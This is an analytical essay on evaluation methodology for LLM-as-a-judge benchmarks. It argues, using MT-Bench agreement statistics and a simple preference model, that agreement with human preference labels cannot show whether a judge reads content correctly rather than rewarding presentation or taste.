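# Why LLM-as-a-judge benchmarks based on human preference do not isolate semantic content judgement

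## What a judge benchmark is and what semantic content judgement means

"LLM-as-a-judge" means using a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, to grade what other language models write. Developers rely on the grades to rank chatbots and to choose between versions of a model, so researchers test the judges too. They usually count how often a judge picks the answer that people picked.

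People sometimes choose an answer because it is right and the other is wrong, and sometimes because both are right but one is easier to read, longer or friendlier. A judge that often agrees with people may therefore be good at recognising correct answers, or it may mostly share people's tastes, and its agreement rate can be the same in both cases.

### Why models judge models, and how

A program can mark a multiple-choice exam but not a travel blog post about Hawaii, which is one of the tasks in MT-Bench. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote the benchmark's 80 two-turn questions for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study of judge models. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that this works badly for stories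 or instructions.

People can mark such answers, but this is slow and expensive. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid annotators about $25 an hour. Each comparison required five verdicts, each with a written reason, and took 12 minutes on average, so it cost about $5. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) put the cost of a comparison by the model GPT-5.5 at around two cents.

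Gu and colleagues formally define an LLM judge's verdict as whatever the model generates from the material under evaluation combined with a context, which is mostly the prompt. A judge is therefore a model together with its prompt, and changing the prompt produces a different judge. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve models with three wordings of the same instructions, in seven languages and on five criteria. The same model came first under all three wordings in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion.

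Judging usually takes one of three forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge gets a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie, though some designers allow no ties and others split them into "both good" and "both bad". Zheng and colleagues told their judges to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, so accuracy was one of six criteria. Pairwise judges often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, which is called position bias. The standard remedy is to run each pair in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins twice. The number of possible pairings also grows quickly as chatbots are added, from 15 for six chatbots to 1,770 for sixty.

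Single-answer scoring avoids that problem. The judge scores one answer, say from 1 to 10, without seeing another. Two answers that differ slightly can get the same score, and scores may shift when the judge model changes.

A judge can also be given a reference answer to compare responses against. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, then the strongest judge, on ten mathematics questions, presenting the answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer.

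### Ranking chatbots and testing judges

The word "benchmark" covers two different things here. One kind ranks chatbots by having a fixed judge grade their answers. MT-Bench works this way when GPT-4 grades a chatbot's 160 answers and the average becomes the chatbot's score. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto also belong to this kind. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) explains that, unlike ordinary tests, these benchmarks need a judge model, spread a small number of questions over many subjects, and require their designers to specify judging criteria as well as a metric. Vague criteria add another source of error.

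A judge benchmark scores the judge, using fixed answers and a reference label for each item. MT-Bench is also a judge benchmark, because Zheng and colleagues collected human votes on the chatbots' answers, and researchers now score judges against those votes. Mikhailov and colleagues list it among a dozen benchmarks for judges and reward models (models that score answers during training). A chatbot's score on MT-Bench therefore measures something different from a judge's score on it.

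A judge's biases affect the rankings it produces. If the judge is biased towards bullet points, chatbots that use them will rank higher, and readers won't be able to tell why from the ranking. A judge benchmark could reveal this bias, provided its own labels don't have the same bias.

### Labels, agreement and chance

Whether that proviso holds depends on where the labels come from. A preference label records which answer one or more people preferred, whatever their reasons. An objective label comes from a check that doesn't depend on taste, such as whether the sum is 280 or whether the code passes its tests. JudgeBench, for instance, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one.

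A preference label combines several judgements into one. Mikhailov and colleagues collected these judgements separately for 2,205 pairs of answers. Their annotators declared a tie on truthfulness in 72.4% of pairs but a tie on overall quality in only 13.8%, so in at least 58.6% of pairs they chose an overall winner while seeing no difference in truthfulness. The winner may still have done more of what the user asked for, which is also a matter of content. The benchmark also leaves out questions that need heavy fact-checking, which probably raises the number of ties on truthfulness. Even so, a label for "better overall" is a poor record of which answer was more truthful.

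Agreement is the share of items on which two judges, human or model, give the same verdict:

agreement = (items with the same verdict) / (all items compared)

When several people vote on each question, Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that the judge and a randomly chosen person agree on a randomly chosen question. By this measure, a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other just by siding with the majority. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement among the humans is 1/3. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement with them is 2/3.

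The chance level is the score a judge would get by guessing. If the judge guesses evenly, this is 33% with three possible verdicts (A, B or tie) and 50% for non-tied agreement, which counts only the items where neither the judge's verdict nor the label is a tie. In general, the agreement expected by chance is each verdict's share of the judge's answers multiplied by its share of the labels, summed over all possible verdicts. When one label is much more common than the others, a judge can score very well by always giving that label. Averaged over the languages and criteria of PRIMEAPE, always giving the most common label scored 66.0%. Only one of the twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored higher, at 68.8%.

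Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 21 judges, including the frontier models of April 2026, and found that kappa on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points below percent agreement for every judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had 85.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.48. Much of this gap comes from pairs that people tied, though the paper attributes it to the correction for chance. The percentage leaves out tied pairs, while kappa evidently includes them. With a chance level of one third, 85.1% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 66%. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how ties were handled.

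### What it is to judge content

Semantic content judgement means identifying what an answer asserts or does, and assessing whether that is correct and meets the request, regardless of presentation. Presentation means the features that can change while the content stays the same: layout, polish, length added by repetition, and markdown formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points. Taste is the weight a rater gives to qualities about which competent raters may reasonably disagree.

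Take the question "Which planet has the shortest day, and how long is it?" and three answers to it.

- Plain: Jupiter. It turns once in just under ten hours.
- Polished: **Shortest day in the solar system.** **Planet:** Jupiter. **Length of day:** just under ten hours.
- Polished but wrong: **Shortest day in the solar system.** **Planet:** Jupiter. **Length of day:** just under sixteen hours.

Going from the plain answer to the polished one is a content-preserving rewrite. Swapping ten hours for sixteen is a meaning-changing edit. The plain answer set against the polished wrong one makes a conflict pair, in which one answer has the better content and the other the more appealing presentation. Three imaginary judges would handle the pairs like this:

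| Pair | Judges content only | Judges polish only | Judges content, then polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain / polished | tie | polished | polished |
| Plain / polished but wrong | plain | polished but wrong | plain |
| Polished / polished but wrong | polished | tie | polished |

The judge in the last column makes no mistakes about content. Its verdict on the top row reflects a preference that many people would share.

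"Semantic" can still cover three different abilities. One is understanding what a text says. A judge can use this ability, without knowing any astronomy, to notice that the plain answer and one polished answer make the same claim and that the other polished answer makes a different one. Gu and colleagues give a prompt that requires only this ability, in which the judge reads an article and a sentence and answers whether the article supports the sentence.

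Determining whether a claim is true is a separate task. To choose between ten hours and sixteen as the length of Jupiter's day, the judge has to know the answer or look it up.

Judging semantic content also includes checking the answer against the request. "Jupiter is the largest planet and has the shortest day" is true, but it is incomplete if it answers only half the question. A request can also make form part of the content. One MT-Bench follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A, so starting a sentence with any other letter is a content error.

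A judge can have one of these abilities without the other, and it may not use an ability it has. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two answers, $115 and $295, to a math problem about buying books. GPT-4 approved $295, although it got the correct answer, $280, when asked to solve the problem by itself. It could do the math but was still misled by the answers it was shown. A reference answer reduces how much the judge needs to know, because the judge only has to check whether two figures match. In the ten-question trial, the reference was GPT-4's own earlier answer, so the drop from 14 failures to 3 did not come from outside knowledge. That sample was tiny, and the model dates from 2023. By spring 2026, in tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6% of JudgeBench's correctness labels.

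### Where content ends and presentation begins

The Jupiter example is easy because bold type doesn't change what a reader would learn about Jupiter. Other features are harder to classify as style or content. Hedging is probably the hardest, and researchers have built tests on opposite views of it.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a judge benchmark in which hedging does not affect whether an answer counts as correct. One item asks for the first prime number above 50. One answer gives 53 but adds "I'm not sure", and the other gives 51 "with a high degree of certainty". The judge should choose 53, and it is biased if it marks that answer down for hedging. This is a sensible rule for a test of correctness.

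But for a person who has to act on an answer, a hedge is part of the message because it indicates how far to trust the answer. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes a prompt that has a judge rate how assertive a statement is from 0 to 1, with special attention to hedges. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses such ratings to measure how well a model's wording tracks its confidence, which one can estimate by sampling the same question repeatedly and checking how often the answers conflict. On its measure, 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated, and current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. A judge trained to ignore hedges such as "I'm not sure" would do well on EMBER but could not provide these ratings.

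Order and emphasis raise the same difficulty. The order of steps in an installation guide is content, but the order of three rivers in a list is presentation unless the user wanted them by length. Bolding a warning usually doesn't change what the text asserts, yet an answer that bolds the brand name and leaves the warning for the last line may mislead a hurried reader.

There seems to be no general rule that settles these cases. Which edits preserve content depends on what the judge is supposed to measure, so the test's designer has to specify that first. Zhao and colleagues argue that source labels count as content if the judge is supposed to measure whether a reader can trace the evidence, but not if it is supposed to measure only the final answer.

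Zhao and colleagues also measured what can happen when judges are told too strongly to ignore presentation. They built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out or weakened a necessary step in its support. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. Under instructions to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer in 71.5% of its verdicts and called the rest ties. Under the strictest wording, a stress test that required ties, GPT-5.5 chose it in 2%. The judges almost never chose the answer with citations instead, but they had also largely stopped registering the missing step.

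## What MT-Bench asked its raters and what its agreement figures show

In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on MT-Bench about as often as the raters agreed with each other, a result that did much to establish LLM judges. Whether this means GPT-4 judged answers as well as a person does depends on what the raters had to do, which models wrote the answers, and how ties are treated.

### How the study worked

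Zheng and colleagues observed that users strongly preferred chatbots trained on conversations to the raw language models they were built from, but that scores on standard tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, did not effectively distinguish the two. They concluded that the standard tests did not measure something people care about, and they built MT-Bench to measure it.

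The 80 two-turn questions fall into eight categories of ten: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, STEM knowledge, and humanities and social science. In one mathematics item, the model must find the value of a cubic function at 2, then find where the function equals zero. In a knowledge item, it must explain how GDP, inflation and unemployment are related, then explain the same thing to a five-year-old.

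Six models answered every question: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. They differed widely in quality. LLaMA-13B has no conversational training, and Vicuna-13B is the same model after training on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The 15 pairings and two turns give 30 comparisons per question and 2,400 in all.

The raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. Each judged at least 20 questions and was paid $20 for 20 questions, or around $35 an hour. These rates imply that raters spent a little under two minutes per question reading two conversations and voting on both turns. That is enough time to form a preference, but probably not to check the facts in an answer about monetary policy.

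This produced about 3,000 votes. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, counted between zero and five human votes per comparison, and found only 761 comparisons with two or more. Agreement between people can be measured only on those comparisons, which are roughly a third of the data.

Zheng and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put their own question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the answer they prefer. They drew 3,000 votes at random from the roughly 30,000 the site had collected in a month. Arena voters judge their own conversations, so the sample can show how often an LLM judge agrees with voters but not how often voters agree with each other.

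### What the raters had to consider

The instruction on MT-Bench's voting page repeats GPT-4's prompt almost word for word. Raters had to choose the answer that followed the user's instructions and answered the question better, weighing the same six criteria as GPT-4 and disregarding the answers' length and order. The human version added one request, to use the tie button "sparsely". Raters could skip up to five questions if unsure, and they could look at a reference solution for some questions, such as those on mathematics and reasoning.

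Accuracy was one of the listed factors, and raters had help checking it for some questions. But each rater cast only one vote per turn, so the votes don't show whether accuracy decided them. Raters were also asked to avoid ties, which pushes them to pick a winner even when they see little difference between the answers, and small differences in taste are then likely to decide the vote.

When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. In the example the paper reproduces, the user wanted headlines about bio-energy that handle its ethical dilemmas carefully, and GPT-4 rejected an answer whose headlines never mention ethics. That is a sound objection to the content, and a person reading quickly could easily miss it.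 But a fluent explanation can also lead people to abandon a correct vote, and the study doesn't separate the two cases. The paper also doesn't report whether changed votes replaced the original ones in the agreement figures.

### The agreement figures

These are the results for GPT-4 as a pairwise judge. A verdict that changed with the order of the answers counts as a tie.

| Who agrees with whom | Ties counted | Ties left out |
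|---|---|---|
| First turn: GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| First turn: two people | 63% | 81% |
| Second turn: GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Second turn: two people | 67% | 82% |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% |

The headline claim of more than 80% agreement comes from the right-hand column. With ties counted, GPT-4's agreement figure is three percentage points above the human figure on the first turn and one point below it on the second.

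On the first turn, 1,343 comparisons match a GPT-4 verdict with a human vote. Leaving out ties removes the 484 in which GPT-4, the person or both declared a tie. The published percentages imply that both did so in only about a third of those 484. When two people are compared, the share is about a quarter. Evidently there was little agreement, among people or between people and GPT-4, on which pairs were too close to call. This matters for semantic content judgement because a judge that looks only at content should declare a tie when two answers differ only in presentation, and non-tied agreement excludes those correct ties.

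*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the judge benchmark LLMBar, cites MT-Bench's 63% as a sign of low human agreement "against a random baseline of 50%". In MT-Bench's own table, the baseline for that figure is 33%, because raters could vote for a tie. The 50% baseline belongs to the other column, where agreement is 81%. Human agreement was therefore better than the comparison suggests, though still moderate. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) examined a subset of MT-Bench with three expert raters and found that two raters agreed 66% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for larger groups of raters, was 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

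The lead of 85% over 81% is also less reliable than it looks. If one treats the comparisons as independent, the four-point gap has a margin of error of about four points. The two figures also don't cover the same pairs. The 85% excludes pairs where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers, which happens mostly when the answers are close in quality. In a separate test of position bias, GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B but on only 67.5% of pairs between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Human raters' verdicts were not filtered this way, and the raters were instructed to avoid ties.

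### How often GPT-4 would have to side with the majority

Even if the lead is real, GPT-4 could have gained it just by agreeing with the majority more often than a typical rater does. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how often.

Suppose that for every pair there is one answer that most people would prefer, and that each rater picks it with probability q. Two raters agree if both pick it or if neither does:

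q² + (1 − q)² = 0.81

This gives q ≈ 0.89. Now let j be the probability that the judge picks the majority's answer. The judge agrees with a random rater if both side with the majority or both go against it:

jq + (1 − j)(1 − q) = 0.85

Solving for j gives about 0.94, so GPT-4 could reach 85% agreement by siding with the majority 94% of the time. A typical rater sides with the majority 89% of the time, so a judge that always did so would reach 89% agreement. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the majority is right about the answers.

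The calculation assumes that q is the same for every pair and that raters and judge choose independently. The first assumption is surely false, since some pairs are much closer than others. At the opposite extreme, people would be unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two people would still agree 81% of the time, but no judge can match a random rater more than half the time on an evenly split pair, so 81% would also be the highest score any judge could get. The real limit presumably lies between 81% and 89%. The raters' choices may not be independent either, since most of the raters were graduate students and may have had similar tastes. If so, "the majority" means the majority of people like them.

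Zheng and colleagues also measured agreement with the majority directly. Without ties, GPT-4 matched the majority 85% of the time on the first turn, and individual raters matched it 90% of the time. But there were only about 1.6 votes per comparison, so the "majority" was often a single person, or two people who disagreed, in which case either answer earned half a point. A rater's own vote also helps to form the majority. With two or three voters and no ties, the share of votes that match the majority always equals (1 + agreement)/2. Here that is (1 + 0.81)/2, or 90.5%, so the raters' 90% follows from their 81% agreement with each other. With so few votes, these figures can't show how often GPT-4 would have matched a large group's preference, so they don't refute the 94% or show that GPT-4 is worse than an ordinary rater at finding the consensus.

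### Weaknesses that the agreement figures hardly register

Several of the study's results seem inconsistent with the idea that high agreement means good judgement of content. One comes from a test of whether judges mistake repetition for information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding anything new. They then inserted the rephrased list above the original, so that five items became ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

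One example question is about the central dogma of molecular biology, the principle that DNA is copied into RNA, which is used to make proteins. The original answer lists the two processes involved, and the padded answer lists each twice. GPT-3.5 described the padded version as "more detailed and accurate". GPT-4 detected the redundancy and chose the original.

| Judge | Preferred the padded list | Agreement with Arena voters, ties left out | Agreement with Arena voters, ties counted |
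|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.7% (2 of 23) | 87% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.3% (21 of 23) | 83% | 54% |
| Claude-v1 | 91.3% (21 of 23) | 84% | 53% |

The padding misled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 about ten times as often as it misled GPT-4, yet their non-tied agreement was within four points of GPT-4's. On the first turn of MT-Bench, Claude-v1 matched GPT-4 at 85%.

The judges do differ in the last column, but probably for another reason. Verdicts that change with the order of the answers count as ties, and the two weaker judges gave many more of them. In a test with pairs of very similar answers, Claude-v1 was consistent in 23.8% of cases and GPT-4 in 65%. The ten-point gap may therefore reflect position bias more than a preference for padding. The sample of twenty-three answers is also small, and Zheng and colleagues report no human votes on the padded answers, so people may have been fooled by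 some of them too. But chatbots don't often repeat an entire list, so this flaw would rarely lower a judge's agreement with people.

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Zheng and colleagues trained a judge directly on votes. Before training, Vicuna-13B was consistent across the two orders in at most 16% of cases and often failed to give a verdict in a usable form. After training on 20,000 Arena votes to predict A, B or a tie, it reached 85.5% non-tied agreement, against 87% for GPT-4. As a chatbot, Vicuna-13B had a win rate of 18% on MT-Bench's mathematics questions, where GPT-4 had 66%, and the votes are unlikely to have taught it much mathematics. More likely it learned what winning answers tend to look like. Some of the signs it picked up may well concern content, such as whether an answer addresses the question at all, but it came within two points of GPT-4 even though it must often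 have been unable to check the answers.

GPT-4 gave LLaMA-7B, a base model, 2.74 out of 10 on MT-Bench. After training on 3,000 selected conversations, the model scored 5.95, while its MMLU score rose from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model "a style preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)".

"Style" may be too narrow a word for this, because a raw model often fails to answer the question, and learning to answer it improves the content. Comparisons between trained models are less affected by this. Training on the full collection of conversations, which had 77 times as much text as the small selection, raised the MMLU score by almost ten more points, to 47.1, but the MT-Bench score by only 0.05. Alpaca-7B, trained on about as much text as the small selection, scored higher on MMLU than the model trained on that selection,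 at 40.1, but only 4.54 on MT-Bench. The answers it learned from averaged 65 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 343 in the small selection. They also came from single exchanges rather than longer conversations. MMLU covers knowledge that many MT-Bench questions don't require, but GPT-4's scores clearly reflected something other than what MMLU measures.

Agreement also rose with the gap between the chatbots being compared, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models with very different win rates. The pool included both LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, so many pairs must have been easy to judge. *Beyond correlation* (2024) warns in general that an overall score for human–machine agreement can obscure discrepancies in the machine's labels, and including many easy pairs can make those discrepancies harder to detect.

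In the MT-Bench paper's opening example, a user asks for three ways the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B repeats a phrase about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B gives separate points on interest rates, inflation and employment, and GPT-4 rightly prefers its answer, calling it "relevant and accurate". But Vicuna's answer says the purchases may raise interest rates on mortgages and car loans, when buying bonds normally raises bond prices and lowers interest rates. GPT-4 missed this mistake, and an agreement score would record only that it picked the better answer.

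The problem was clearest in mathematics. Telling GPT-4 to solve each question before judging the answers reduced its failures on the ten mathematics questions from 14 in 20 trials to 6, but it sometimes copied an error from one of the answers into its own solution. In a logic puzzle about fruit prices, both chatbots gave the same wrong answer. GPT-4 judged both correct and chose the one it found clearer and more concise, although it solved the puzzle correctly when asked separately.

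Such failures can have little effect on average agreement. Mathematics makes up ten of the 80 questions. If every question had the same number of votes, a judge that flipped a coin on those ten and agreed with people 90% of the time on the others would still score 85%. JudgeBench results show that recent judges are much better at recognising correct answers, but their agreement with people on MT-Bench could not have shown this.

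### The case for preference as the target

None of this refutes what Zheng and colleagues set out to show. They wanted an affordable way to approximate human preference, which they regarded as a direct measure of a chatbot's usefulness in open-ended conversation. For that purpose, the judge's scores should reflect taste as well as content. No single travel blog post about Hawaii is the correct one, and a developer whose users like warm, well-organised answers has good reason to want a judge that scores such answers highly.

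"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" recommends combining preference benchmarks with capability tests such as MMLU, because no single benchmark can determine a model's quality. It lists among its limitations that it neglects safety and merges accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure, and it suggests that later work separate those three qualities. It does not argue that a judge's agreement with people proves that the judge understands content.

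Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) defend judges on similar grounds in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* They conclude from earlier work that well-prompted judges agree with people at or above the human ceiling in subjective domains. It makes little sense to expect a model to agree with people more than people agree with each other.

MT-Bench gives less support than Huang and colleagues suggest for the idea that an LLM judge can match the human consensus better than individual people do. They say GPT-4 did so on Chatbot Arena, but the MT-Bench paper reports no such comparison for Arena. Its figures for MT-Bench point the other way, with 85% for GPT-4 and 90% for individual people, though they may be weak evidence. Huang and colleagues' own study of emotional-support conversations doesn't settle the matter either. The judges' scores correlated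 at about 0.40 with human ratings, which they describe as at or below the level of agreement among people.

More careful tests of the human ceiling give mixed results. Calderon and colleagues leave out one rater at a time and compare how well the model and that rater agree with the remaining raters. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the raters, with some allowance for its lower cost. On MT-Bench, none of six models passed, including GPT-4o, which matched the majority vote on 68% of items. Each item had only about two raters, so the "remaining raters" were usually one person, and such noisy data make the test hard to pass. The failure is weak evidence that GPT-4o was worse than a person, but it does show that parity on MT-Bench depends on how one measures it.

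*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports many more ratings per item, but on a small sample. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same 25 MT-Bench items. On a scale from 0 to 5, the reliability of the average score was 0.90 for the people and 0.63 for the models, where 1 is perfectly reliable. Part of that gap comes from averaging over twelve raters instead of six. For a single rater, the figures are roughly 0.43 and 0.22. People evidently share a standard on these questions, even if any two of them often disagree, and the models shared one to a lesser degree. Agreement between the human average and the model average ranged from 0.47 to 0.57, depending on the scale. But the two averages typically differed by less than a tenth of the scale, so the coefficients may be low partly because most items got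 similar scores.

The case for model judges is stronger with current models. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) takes three human labels for each item and replaces one with a model's. The model passes if agreement within the group falls by no more than a small margin. The paper tested 18 models on 20 datasets, not including MT-Bench. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. On MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, chance-corrected agreement was 0.28 among people and 0.33 when Gemini's verdicts replaced one person's. On that dataset, a current model seems to track the shared preference at least as well as another human rater would.

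A pass means less when people rarely agree with each other. In most of the preference datasets that Omar and colleagues used, human agreement was below 0.2, the level below which they advise against relying on the test. They could compare passing with accuracy on one dataset, which contains images with known correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But people label those images correctly 94% of the time, so agreeing with them is nearly the same as being right. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and the model limits every test that relies on human labels.

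## Why agreement with preferences cannot reveal how well a judge reads content

GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of the non-tied pairs in MT-Bench, but that figure does not show how well it read the answers. More votes would not have helped, because judges with very different abilities can get the same score on a benchmark of any size.

### A model of a rater's choice

Researchers often describe choices between two options with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. In the version that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use in *Distributional Preference Learning*, each answer has a utility u, a number for how much the rater values it:

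P(A chosen over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

The right-hand side equals σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, so the probability of choosing A depends only on A's lead over B, u(A) − u(B). With no lead, the rater chooses A half the time. A lead of 2 raises this to 88%, and a lead of 3 to 95%.

To separate content from everything else, one can split the lead into three parts:

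P(a rater chooses A over B) = σ(α·ΔC + β·ΔP + t)

Here ΔC is how much better A's content is than B's, and ΔP is how much more appealing A's presentation is. The weights α and β set how much each difference counts. The taste term t is the rater's leaning towards A, which varies from person to person. For example, a rater might favour A because they like dry answers. Using a single number for content is a simplification, since it combines correctness and relevance.

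A judge's verdicts can follow the same formula with different weights. Suppose that raters give content and presentation a weight of 1 each and have no personal leanings, and that the answers in every pair differ by one unit in each. When one answer is better on both, raters choose it 88% of the time. In a conflict pair, the two differences cancel out, and raters choose each answer half the time.

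Now take a judge with a weight of 3 on content and 0 on presentation, and another with 0 on content and 3 on presentation. When one answer is better in both respects, each judge picks it 95% of the time and agrees with a random rater about 84% of the time:

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.05 ≈ 0.84

On conflict pairs, each judge agrees with a random rater half the time, because the raters are evenly split. The two judges therefore get the same agreement score whatever the mix of pairs, as would any other judge whose two weights add up to 3. But on conflict pairs the content judge picks the better content 95% of the time and the presentation judge 5% of the time.

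If raters cared more about content, these two judges would start to score differently on conflict pairs. Each score would still be one number that depends on two unknown weights. Recovering the weights would require measuring content and presentation separately in every pair and then looking at the individual verdicts. Even this fails if the answer with better content always has better presentation too.

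### An example with 100 pairs

The same thing happens in a simpler setting without probabilities. Imagine a judge benchmark made up of three kinds of pairs:

- In 40 pairs, one answer has both the better content and the better presentation, and people choose it.
- In 10 conflict pairs, people choose the better content five times and the better presentation five times.
- In 50 pairs, the content is equally good, and people choose the better presentation.

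A judge that reads content perfectly and guesses when the content is equal agrees with people on 40 + 5 + 25 = 70 pairs. A judge that looks only at presentation agrees on 40 + 5 + 50 = 95, though it is wrong on all ten conflict pairs. A third judge, which reads content perfectly and uses presentation only to break ties, also agrees on 95 but is right on all ten conflict pairs.

The 50 equal pairs are not an outlandish assumption. In more than half of Mikhailov and colleagues' pairs, annotators chose a winner without seeing any difference in truthfulness, which is one part of content. Still, the result depends heavily on the mix of pairs and on what people do with them:

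| Benchmark | Content only | Presentation only | Content, then presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| People split evenly on the equal pairs | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| People choose the better content in all conflict pairs | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| No equal pairs | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| No equal pairs, and people choose the better content in all conflict pairs | 100% | 80% | 100% |
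| 90 pairs with both advantages on one side, 4 conflict pairs (split 2 to 2), 6 equal pairs | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| 40 pairs with both advantages on one side, 50 conflict pairs (45 choices for content), 10 equal pairs | 90% | 55% | 95% |

Removing the equal pairs gives all three judges the same score, and correcting the labels on conflict pairs still leaves the presentation judge ahead of the one that reads only content. It takes both changes to put the presentation judge last. In general, the content-only judge scores higher than the presentation-only judge when

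(conflict pairs) × (2h − 1) > (equal pairs) / 2

where h is the share of conflict pairs in which people choose the better content. Agreement tracks content well when conflict pairs are common, people judge them correctly, and few pairs have equal content.

A very high score can also put an upper limit on how many conflict pairs a judge got wrong. If a benchmark has ten correctly labelled conflict pairs and the judge disagrees with only three labels in total, it must have got at least seven of the ten right. But this reasoning requires knowing which pairs are conflict pairs and that their labels are correct, and a preference label alone shows neither.

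### What it would take for agreement to be a valid measure

Psychologists faced this difficulty long ago with tests of intelligence and personality. They call what a test is supposed to measure a construct, and construct validity is the extent to which the scores measure it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats construct validity as a matter of degree and distinguishes seven aspects of it. Two are especially relevant to judge benchmarks, where the construct is semantic content judgement and the measurement is the agreement score.

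Convergent validity means that a measurement correlates with other validated measurements of the same construct. A judge benchmark would have it if the judges that agreed most with human preferences were also the best at, for example, spotting answers with known errors. Discriminant validity means that a measurement correlates with measurements of something else only as far as the two things are related. A judge benchmark lacks it if favouring bullet points raises a judge's score. The invented benchmark lacks both, since a judge that reads content perfectly comes last and one that ignores content ties for first.

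*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) argues that early research on LLM judges relied mainly on convergent evidence, meaning correlations between the judges' scores and human scores. These correlations validate a judge only if the human scores are valid, and Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that they generally are. One of their examples is SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries that many papers use to test judges. Its raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, using a definition that covered the grammar and writing of individual sentences. Of three later papers that had judges score fluency, one kept this definition but confusingly added "disfluency", one wrote its own, and one gave none. The judges saw summaries singly or in pairs, and some used scales from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. Their scores could therefore correlate with the human scores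 because of something other than fluency.

Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between unvalidated measures can give "a false sense of security". COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, counts arrests as crimes. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that do the same, even though police sometimes arrest innocent people and miss guilty ones.

Agreement between two methods is also weaker evidence of validity when the methods are alike. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on a continuum, with agreement between very similar methods at the reliability end and agreement between very different methods at the validity end. On MT-Bench, people and GPT-4 read the same answers with almost the same instructions, so any layout feature that attracted both would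 have raised their agreement. By this standard, the MT-Bench figures are closer to reliability than most readers probably assume.

A test can also fail because it correlates too highly with a test of something else. Campbell and Fiske describe a 1936 study of a social intelligence test whose sense-of-humour section correlated at 0.48 with the comprehension section of a general mental test. It correlated at only 0.30 and 0.31 with two other sections of its own test, on remembering faces and recognising mental states, so it was hardly measuring a separate social intelligence.

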